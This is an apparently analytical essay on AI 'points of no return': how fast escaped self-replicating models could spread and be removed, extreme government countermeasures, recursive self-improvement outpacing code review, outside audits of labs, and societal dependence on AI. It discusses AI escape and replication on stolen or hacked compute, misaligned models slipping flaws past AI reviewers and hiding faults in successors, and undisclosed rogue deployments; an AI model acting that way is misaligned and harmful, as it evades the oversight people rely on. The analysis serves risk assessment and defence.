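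Both positions seem right for different models. For now, the models that can hide most easily are also the less capable ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes and 16 chips per copy, would be conspicuous almost anywhere outside a large AI data centre. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single chip that anyone can rent for one or two dollars an hour, and the chip's owner could easily mistake the model for a customer's project. At those prices, 1,000 rented copies would cost $168,000 to $336,000 a week. A replicating model has to earn that money, steal it, or use hacked machines whose owners may notice the electricity bill and the missing capacity.

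Hintze also asked whether language models could evolve. Copies of a weight file are identical, so natural selection has no variation to act on. Models can avoid this by training their offspring from scratch, and Hintze got very small models to reproduce and adapt that way. But when he had a small commercial-type model teach its successor, the training took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the successor acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Reproducing this way still takes too much data and computing to be practical for large models.

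Exact copies share their weaknesses, so a method for finding one copy may work for many. The copies could still change their behaviour without evolving, since a capable agent can write new software, keep notes and share them with other copies.

### When the population shrinks

The copying time of under an hour in Palisade's trial can't be a realistic doubling time. A population that doubled every hour would pass a billion copies in 30 hours, long after it had run out of machines. Suppose instead that finding machines limits the copies to doubling once a week, and that defenders then remove a fixed share s of them:

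copies next week = copies now × 2 × (1 − s)

The population shrinks when 2 × (1 − s) is less than 1, so defenders have to remove more than half of all copies every week. Starting from 100 copies:

| Share removed each week | Weekly change | Copies after 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | × 2.0 | 102,400 |
| 40% | × 1.2 | 619 |
| 50% | × 1.0 | 100 |
| 60% | × 0.8 | 11 |
| 90% | × 0.2 | 0 |

If the number of copies grows by a factor of g each week before removals, the share removed each week has to exceed 1 − 1/g for the population to shrink. That is about 67% for copies that triple every week and 90% for copies that increase tenfold.

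An average removal rate can hide a group that keeps growing. For example, 90 of the 100 copies might run where defenders remove 80% a week, and the other ten in countries or companies that cooperate little, where defenders remove 20%. If each group spreads only among its own kind of machine, the total falls to 52 after one week and 40 after two, so the defenders appear to be winning. The total then rises because the protected group grows by 60% a week, reaching about 1,100 copies after ten weeks.

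### Escape and irreversibility

Assuming that defenders remove a fixed share of the copies is also optimistic, because it means they remove more copies as the population grows. Suppose instead that they can find and remove at most 500 copies a week. A population of 400 doubles to 800, falls to 300 and is gone two weeks later. A population of 600 doubles to 1,200, falls to 700 and keeps growing. The point of no return is therefore 500 copies, which a single escaped copy reaches after about nine weeks if nobody interferes.

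If the first copy leaves a visible sign, and defenders take 14 days to recognise it and 30 to organise the removal, their margin is 63 − 14 − 30 = 19 days. If recognition instead takes 122 days, as is typical of espionage, the margin is 63 − 122 − 30 = −89 days. A growing population would probably be detected sooner than a single spy, because each new victim is another chance of detection. Doubling the defenders' capacity to 1,000 removals a week would give them only one more week.

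A model's escape may become irreversible only months later, or never. Incident responders can handle a few copies of a weak model on machines whose owners want them gone. But if a model spreads to new machines faster than people can clean up the old ones, the same number of copies could be enough to make the escape permanent. Even after people remove every running copy, someone could start the process again from a file on a forgotten disk.

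Responders spend much of their time working out what is happening. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise four times in which participants played the US National Security Council's top committee during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants had to diagnose the situation before they could recommend a response to the president. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare rapid, flexible containment measures in advance, which would at least shorten the delay after diagnosis.

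### Looking for loose models from outside

Governments and researchers may be able to use public information to detect an escape, without waiting for developers to report it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with specialists in intelligence, security and AI. It lists 12 kinds of trace that outsiders could look for and rates each for feasibility and value.

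They rate conversations that users post online highly on both counts. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used such transcripts to document hundreds of incidents. Another promising indicator is an agent doing far more than its task requires, or applying very sophisticated methods to a trivial goal. Round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace is a poor indicator because it is easy to imitate.

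Replication is among the hardest things to detect. Bollinger and colleagues consider evidence of a system spreading across computers highly valuable, but rate the feasibility of finding it as low unless regulators can demand data from the companies involved. Their most reliable detection point is traffic to the few cloud companies that supply inference for leading models, since an agent has to contact one of them every time it reasons. This would work well against an agent that relies on those companies, but it would miss a model that runs its own weights on hacked machines, which is the case that matters most here. The team acknowledges that local hosting reduces what outsiders can see, and that they can't detect a loss of control in real time from public information.

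When the paper appeared in June 2026, a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, there was no confirmed case to test these methods on. Public data might still speed up detection by linking incidents that each victim considers isolated.

### Extreme countermeasures

If ordinary removal failed, a government might consider attacking the infrastructure the copies depend on. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three measures that the United States could conceivably take alone, quickly and with worldwide effect. It assumes an extreme case, in which a globally distributed AI threatens humanity and can function without human maintenance.

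The most destructive measure would be to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, a windowless, metal-clad building reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may be well shielded. The pulses could cripple the power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

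Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. The United States could try to disable the root servers of the domain name system, the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the 12 root server operators have headquarters there. But stored copies of the directory would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Stopping the large networks that direct traffic would require control over many foreign companies at once. Physically disconnecting everything would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as private links and satellites.

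In the growth example, a perfect internet shutdown would stop the copies from spreading to new machines. Defenders could then win by removing any fixed share of the copies each week, however small. But the shutdown itself would not remove any copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI systems against the rogue one, either to use up the computing power it needs or to hunt down and delete its copies. The systems hunting it would have an advantage because their operators could give them whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But they would also need enough independence to outwit it, and might then escape human control themselves. Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the others, but highly speculative.

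The paper leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre, which Vermeer expects to be better when people know where the copies are. His pessimism therefore applies to copies that have already spread worldwide. He concludes that governments should agree on coordinated responses before a crisis and, above all, prevent one.

### Amodei's forecast and the sceptics

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the most prominent recent warning in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He worried that within six to twelve months (between March and September 2027), a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He based his warning on the attack on Hugging Face, arguing that more capable agents that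 were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, before that attack and Palisade's tests, was more cautious. It found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, and called the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*.

Several security specialists interviewed in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) rejected Amodei's scenario. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions skip the steps between concept and reality. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute said that ordinary botnets cost little to run,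 but AI agents need a model and computing power, which he called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Suppliers of commercial models can cut attackers off, and attackers who use open models still have to pay for the computing.

The chip scarcity Lee describes is a real limit, but it may be a weaker one than it sounds. The hijacked computers in a botnet don't each have to run the model. A few hundred copies on good hardware could direct a very large number of ordinary machines, so the scarcity limits the number of copies much more than the number of victims. Defenders would have fewer places to shut down, provided they could find them.

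A swarm also would not need to control the entire internet to do serious damage. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. The sceptics' objections mostly concern what a swarm would need today, while Amodei's dates depend on how fast AI improves over the coming year. He believes progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

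## AI research that outruns its overseers

Amodei's dates depend on a feedback loop. AI systems help design, train and test new ones that are better at this work, so the generation after them arrives sooner or improves by more. Developers call the fully automated version recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

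*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three loops through which AI can speed up its own development. AI can improve software (algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model), design better chips and, with robots, build more chip factories. A new leading model takes about three months to train, a new stock of chips takes many months to produce, and a factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect the software loop to start first because the work is all done on computers and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows. This loop is also the hardest to see from outside because it requires no new chips or factories.

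### The condition for acceleration

Without more chips, progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software efficiency, which is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. A developer whose AI systems do all the research might have enough chips to run 1,000 of them. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run 2,000.

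Economists use r for the number of efficiency doublings that each doubling of effort produces. If r is 1.2, doubling the number of AI researchers makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient (2^1.2). The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many researchers, so the next doubling takes less time. If r is 0.8, the software becomes only about 1.7 times as efficient (2^0.8). The difficulty of finding further improvements then grows faster than the workforce, so progress slows.

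Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) express this as a formula in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

growth rate of software efficiency = c × A^(λ − β)

A is the current efficiency and c is a constant. λ measures how much additional researchers contribute, β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better, and r is λ ÷ β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. The table below assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the recent pace. It leaves out any jump in speed when AI first replaces the human researchers.

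| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to become 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 months | 5.2 months | 7.8 months | 30 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.2 | 4.5 months | 3.9 months | 2.6 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 4.5 months | 2.4 months | 0.4 months | 9 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance that the software loop accelerates by itself at about 50%, and the chance for all three loops together at about 90%, but the three-loop version requires building factories, which takes time. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the areas, the 90% interval extends below 1.

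Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings are enough to make progress more than ten times as fast:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 17 months

A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The estimates behind this calculation come from years when developers were also buying many more chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips. If so, r is lower. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and counting them could make r higher. Physical limits on software efficiency mean r can't stay above 1 forever, though Davidson and colleagues guess, with wide uncertainty, that software could become about a trillion times as efficient before reaching them.

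### Computing power as the bottleneck

The main objection is that research needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A developer that replaced 1,000 human researchers with a million AI researchers, but bought no more chips, could run at most a thousandth as many experiments per researcher.

How much this matters depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and for the large training runs by the same factor. But if small experiments can show what will work in a large model, the objection is much weaker. Researchers already extrapolate from small runs, though some methods show their value only at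 large scale. Chan and colleagues consider the question open, and the companies hold most of the data that could settle it.

The number of AI systems available to do research is less likely to be the constraint. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. In one set of research tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would need no more computing power than today's, and that none of OpenAI's capacity goes to customers.

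Tasks that AI can't speed up also limit how much it can accelerate research. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the process would be only five times as fast. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of automation inside the company, gives human code review as an example of a bottleneck Anthropic has already run into. This bottleneck is worrying because the quickest way for a company to remove it is to review less.

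### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI.

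Claude is weaker at deciding what to work on, but it is improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen badly and taken a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

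OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents now do 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in the company's research organisation. Until June they did less than one day. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but concedes that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

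The best outside measurement comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

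Before this assessment, people disagreed about how much making staff more productive would speed up overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* countered that a roughly fivefold speedup in people's work would probably be enough. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model have since told METR that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People tend to overestimate such gains, but a near-doubling of the pace of progress fits Redwood's estimate better than Anthropic's.

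AI can't yet replace the staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of six models, among them Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the organization's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. This is compatible with METR's result, because a model can greatly speed up a laboratory when staff assign and correct its work but still do badly when working alone.

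### A backlog that doubles

Imagine a laboratory whose reviewers can check 120 changes to its code each week. People and AI together produce 100 changes a week at first, and the number doubles every three months:

changes per week = 100 × 2^(weeks ÷ 13)

The reviewers start with time to spare, but output passes 120 after 13 × log2(1.2) = 3.4 weeks.

| Week | Changes per week | Share checked | Unread changes so far |
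|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| 13 | 200 | 60% | 350 |
| 26 | 400 | 30% | 2,500 |
| 39 | 800 | 15% | 8,500 |
| 52 | 1,600 | 7.5% | 21,900 |

Doubling the number of reviewers would give the laboratory only another 13 weeks. It would need more than 13 times the original number to check everything at the end of the year. If it stopped all new work instead, the original reviewers would need three and a half years to read the backlog.

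A three-month doubling time is faster than anything Anthropic has reported. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer over about 18 months equals three doublings, or one every six months. At the six-month rate, the imaginary laboratory would exceed its capacity to check changes after seven weeks, and after a year it would check 30% of them.

Suppose the laboratory's managers consider the backlog out of hand when the unread changes would take a year to read, which in the faster case happens in week 35. If they notice the problem in a quarterly report after 13 weeks and need 13 more to agree on a limit to new changes, they have 35 − 13 − 13 = 9 weeks to spare. If they first spend another quarter trying to hire reviewers, the margin is 35 − 13 − 26 = −4 weeks, meaning they agree on the limit four weeks too late.

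There is some evidence of a similar decline in real projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. People still reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement, the same share as before. But the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines reviewed fell to 46% of its earlier level for those changes and to 36% for changes made with AI.

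Fewer comments could mean that the code got better, and public projects differ from the private work of leading laboratories. But reviewers reading changes less carefully before approving them would also produce this pattern. A company that counted only the share of changes reviewed would have missed this pattern.

### When AI shares the checking

The obvious remedy is to have AI do some of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed code change. When the company ran it on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

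If one in a hundred of the imaginary laboratory's 1,600 weekly changes has a serious flaw, there are 16 flawed changes a week. Reviewers who read 120 changes at random would find about one of them. Suppose an AI reviewer instead reads every change and passes the 100 most suspicious to people. If it catches a third of the flaws, people see about five a week and 11 still get through. This is a large improvement, but it relies on several assumptions.

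One assumption is that the reviewer is as good at finding flaws in AI-written code as in the code Anthropic tested it on, which Anthropic's engineers had written. If one model both writes and reviews a change, it may make the same mistake twice. Another assumption is that the author isn't trying to deceive the reviewer. A misaligned model that knew the reviewer well could introduce flaws the reviewer was likely to miss. The reviewer also has to improve as fast as output grows, or the flaws it misses will pile up as the human backlog did.

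People also need a way to measure how much the AI reviewer misses. In the example, they have time to review 20 more changes a week, which they could pick at random from the 1,500 the AI approved. With 11 flawed changes among those 1,500, they would find one about every seven weeks, and output would grow by 45% in that time.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to check and leaving fewer people who know the systems in detail. It can also narrow the gap, because AI agents leave fuller records than people do, can be monitored around the clock without the objections staff would raise, and free researchers to spend more time checking if their employer lets them.

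The team proposes 14 measures of automation and its effects. The most direct test of AI reviewers is to instruct a model to sabotage experiments and count how often the company's checks catch it. Other measures include how researchers divide their time, how many flaws are later found in work that people reviewed compared with work they didn't, and which actions AI may take without approval. None of the measures has an agreed level at which a company must stop. Several also reveal problems late, since a flaw counts only after someone has found it.

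### Can AI judge safety research?

If AI could also do the research on making AI safe, oversight might keep up. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. However, their solution didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People had also chosen the problem and how to score the results.

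The agents had a score to improve, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues suspect that safety research in general may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure. If models try to hide misbehaviour, for example, researchers may be unable to tell whether a new method has made them safer.

When there is no score, someone has to judge whether an idea is good. AI has shown some skill at this in research that can be measured. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

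In that experiment, the benchmark showed which idea was better. A safety proposal may have no such test, so people would have to decide whether to trust the AI's judgement without a result to check it against. Until they have a way to decide that, AI that produces safety research quickly also adds to the work people have to review.

### Three candidate crossings

People could pass a point of no return in automated research in at least three ways, which differ in how sharp they are and how hard they are to undo.

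**Review no longer covers the work.** This happens gradually and is reversible at first, because a company can stop accepting changes and review the ones it already has. Reversal gets harder once the company has trained new models with code or data that nobody checked. Bodkin and colleagues point out that removing a flaw from a trained model may require retraining it, and that the flaw may be impossible to detect.

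If a misaligned model helps train its successor, writes the tests and reviews the results, it could pass on its faults, and every report about the successor would come from a system with a reason to hide them. The faults could then go undetected indefinitely. A company can still go back as long as it has an independent check, such as an older model it trusts or a team that understands the work. Such teams may be hard to rebuild. In experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues cite, software developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood its concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

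Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to notice early when overseers stop understanding AI research. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research at short notice and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, work on that piece would stop until they could. No company has tried this, and staff might cram for the audits, but the audits would test whether staff understand the research, which a count of reviewed changes doesn't.

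**People can't unlearn the methods AI discovers.** This threshold is sharp. Once AI has found a way to train models with much less compute, shutting down the AI doesn't take the method back. If the loop made training 32 times as efficient, a run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 313, and a treaty that monitored only sites with more than 1,000 chips would no longer cover it. In the table above, a 32-fold gain takes 17 months if r is 1.2 and nine months if r is 1.9.

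The second crossing seems the most dangerous, because it removes the signs that people would need to recognise the other two. It is also the hardest to assign a date to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, although the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at leading laboratories. As Bodkin and colleagues note, the interviewees also doubted that anyone could draw an effective red line. One argued that the more concrete a line is, the less it relates to the danger it is meant to mark.

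### Who outside a developer could see it

Developers use their best models internally first, so outsiders can miss an acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became clear when METR added the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment, between July and October 2026.

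A model can speed up research even if its developer never releases it, so governments that rely on public releases for warning would get none. Much of the evidence exists only inside the companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore want policymakers to consider requiring developers to give governments and outside auditors standard measures, such as the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency gains.

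Outsiders have recently gained better access to AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first study of the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. Since October, six METR employees have had laptops, office space and access at Anthropic similar to those of the company's own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can't block their reports. It can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

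OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. A delay of a few months would matter a great deal if the speed of AI progress were doubling in less than a year.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that six people can't audit a leading AI laboratory and will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. This is the backlog problem again, with fewer reviewers. Krell's proposed test is whether Anthropic adds inspectors as its models become more capable. Six people can still find a lot if they choose well what to examine, and they can find out that changes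 are going unread without reading every change themselves.

Secrecy limits what the public learns from such work. METR studied Anthropic's pace separately from the embedded team, and Anthropic removed much of the detail, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. His argument is reasonable, since nobody could take the roadmap back. But it also gives a careful developer reason to hide the evidence outsiders need to judge how close the loop is to running by itself.

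Recent events roughly indicate how long detection could take. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025. The company published its account of automation eight months later, and METR's assessment appeared 13 months after the speedup. On the averaged estimates, a government would have 17 months from full automation until progress was ten times as fast. If it took six months to respond, it would have three months to spare after an eight-month detection delay (17 − 8 − 6 = 3) but would be two months late after a 13-month delay (17 − 13 − 6 = −2). No company has reached full automation yet, so a government that treated today's partial automation as the first sign would have more time.

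Such a sign can easily be disputed. Anthropic's policy, for example, sets a threshold at which AI dramatically accelerates research, and in October the company thought its models might plausibly reach it by early 2027. After reading the company's assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that the models appeared to have crossed it already.

Even if a government recognised the problem, restricting one dangerous model may do little to slow the research that produces the next one, unless the limit also covers the chips. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August over their hacking ability, the chips assigned to training experiments with them fell by 59% within a week. But researchers moved chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

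## Economic dependence and entrenched deployment

A society can pass a point of no return by coming to depend on AI, even if no one steals a model or loses control of one. Companies, hospitals and government offices hand work to AI one task at a time, usually for sensible reasons, and each could take the work back if it can find people who still know how to do it. If most organisations make the same choice, few such people remain, though no single organisation's decision caused the shortage. The result is entrenched deployment, in which AI is so built into work and institutions that removing it is slow, expensive or politically blocked.

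### A fallback that shrinks

A hypothetical benefits office has to process 10,000 claims a week. Soon after it adopts AI, its staff could still process 9,000 without AI. Some years later, after retirements and unfilled posts, they could process only 3,000.

If the AI fails for a week, the office falls 1,000 claims behind in the early case and 7,000 behind in the later one. The office would need one week or seven, respectively, to catch up if it could process 1,000 extra claims a week once the AI is back.

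Giving up AI for good is much harder, because the office has to train new staff and only experienced people can train them. Suppose each employee handles ten claims a week without AI, training takes six months, and three experienced employees can train one newcomer alongside their normal work. The staff can then grow by a third every six months. An office with 900 people reaches the necessary 1,000 in six months. An office with 300 grows to 400, 533, 711 and 948, and takes two and a half years to reach 1,000.

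| | Can do 90% of its work without AI | Can do 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims delayed by a one-week shutdown | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Time to catch up once the AI is back | 1 week | 7 weeks |
| Time to rebuild full capacity without AI | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| Backlog at the end of the rebuilding | 26,000 | 548,000 |

The later office loses seven times as much in a one-week shutdown, but its backlog after rebuilding is 21 times as large and equals more than a year of claims. Managers who judge their dependence by how well they cope with short outages will underestimate it.

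The office could rebuild faster by hiring trained people from elsewhere. Suppose ten such offices each need 1,000 experienced staff and have 300. Any one of them could hire 700 people from the other nine and be back at full strength within weeks, but all ten together need 10,000 people and have only 3,000. The managers of each office can therefore truthfully report that their own decision is easy to reverse, even though it would be hard to reverse all ten together.

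As with the tax office earlier, the date of the crossing depends on the chosen threshold. If the threshold is a rebuilding time of one year, the crossing comes when staff can do less than about 56% of the work unaided. Suppose their unaided capacity starts at 90% and falls by ten percentage points a year, so that it passes that level after 3.4 years. If managers discover the decline after one year, in an annual drill without AI, and need another year to start hiring again, their margin is 3.4 − 1 − 1 = 1.4 years. If they hold no drills and discover the decline in a long outage after four years, their margin is 3.4 − 4 − 1 = −1.6 years.

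### Early ignorance and late expense

David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

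This is known as Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge advised people to make decisions that stay easy to correct, and didn't think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. For the benefits office, that means paying for more trained staff than it needs on a normal day. The extra expense is hard to defend in a budget meeting because the spare staff produce nothing visible until the AI fails.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a technology can become locked in even if many of its users would have preferred something else. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more useful to each adopter as more people adopt it.

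When the model is applied to AI, firms choose one after another, in random order, between AI and human staff for some task. Half value AI ten points more than staff, and the other half value staff ten points more than AI. Each earlier adopter adds one point to the value of the method it chose, because suppliers, courses and software grow up around that method. At first every firm follows its own preference. But once AI is 11 firms ahead, even a firm that prefers staff does better with AI, and so does every firm after it.

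On average, one method gets 11 firms ahead after 121 choices, and the order in which firms happen to choose determines which method it is. The incentive needed to reverse the lead also grows with every adopter. When AI is 500 firms ahead, a government has to offer the next staff-preferring firm more than 490 points to get it to choose staff.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that lock-in does much harm in practice. In 1990 they examined its most famous supposed case, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little evidence that the rival layout was better. Firms abandon a technology when the gain from switching is large enough. This is a strong objection to the claim that users get stuck with a worse technology. It is weaker for AI, which could be the better choice for every firm that uses it and still leave all of them without a fallback.

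### Losing skills

The office example assumes that people get worse at work they no longer do themselves. The evidence for this in medicine is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to help spot growths during colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at the 1,443 examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

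The Polish study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so differences in the patients or the season may have affected the result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss in a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used the software. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% after, which is not a significant change. But the trial was small enough that its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

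AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with detection software later performed better, though the study included only six doctors. Whether people lose skills probably depends on how they use AI, and an experienced doctor whose skills decline can presumably practise again.

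A profession is harder to rebuild if people never enter it. Undergraduate enrolment in US computer science fell by 12.4% in autumn 2026, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026). Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports two-year losses of 18.4% for undergraduate programmes and 27.1% for graduate ones. Each student who chooses another subject in 2026 means one fewer programmer in 2030, so employers would notice the gap for years even if enrolment recovered next year.

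In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predicted this pattern and called it anticipatory disinvestment. People and companies stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, and the resulting shortage makes replacement more likely. The decline can therefore start before AI is able to do the job.

The enrolment figures are weaker evidence than they look because they are preliminary, come from 46% of the reporting institutions, and don't separate out international students, whose numbers have fallen partly because of visa policy. KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026) quotes Matthew Holsapple, the research director behind the data, who attributed the previous year's drop both to fewer international students and to the rise of AI. He welcomed the change in students' choices. Engineering enrolment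 rose by more than 6% in 2026, so some students who would have studied programming may be learning related skills instead.

### Contracts, users and political weight

While skills decline, companies sign contracts that assume people will keep using AI. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, that run until 2045. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, and the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

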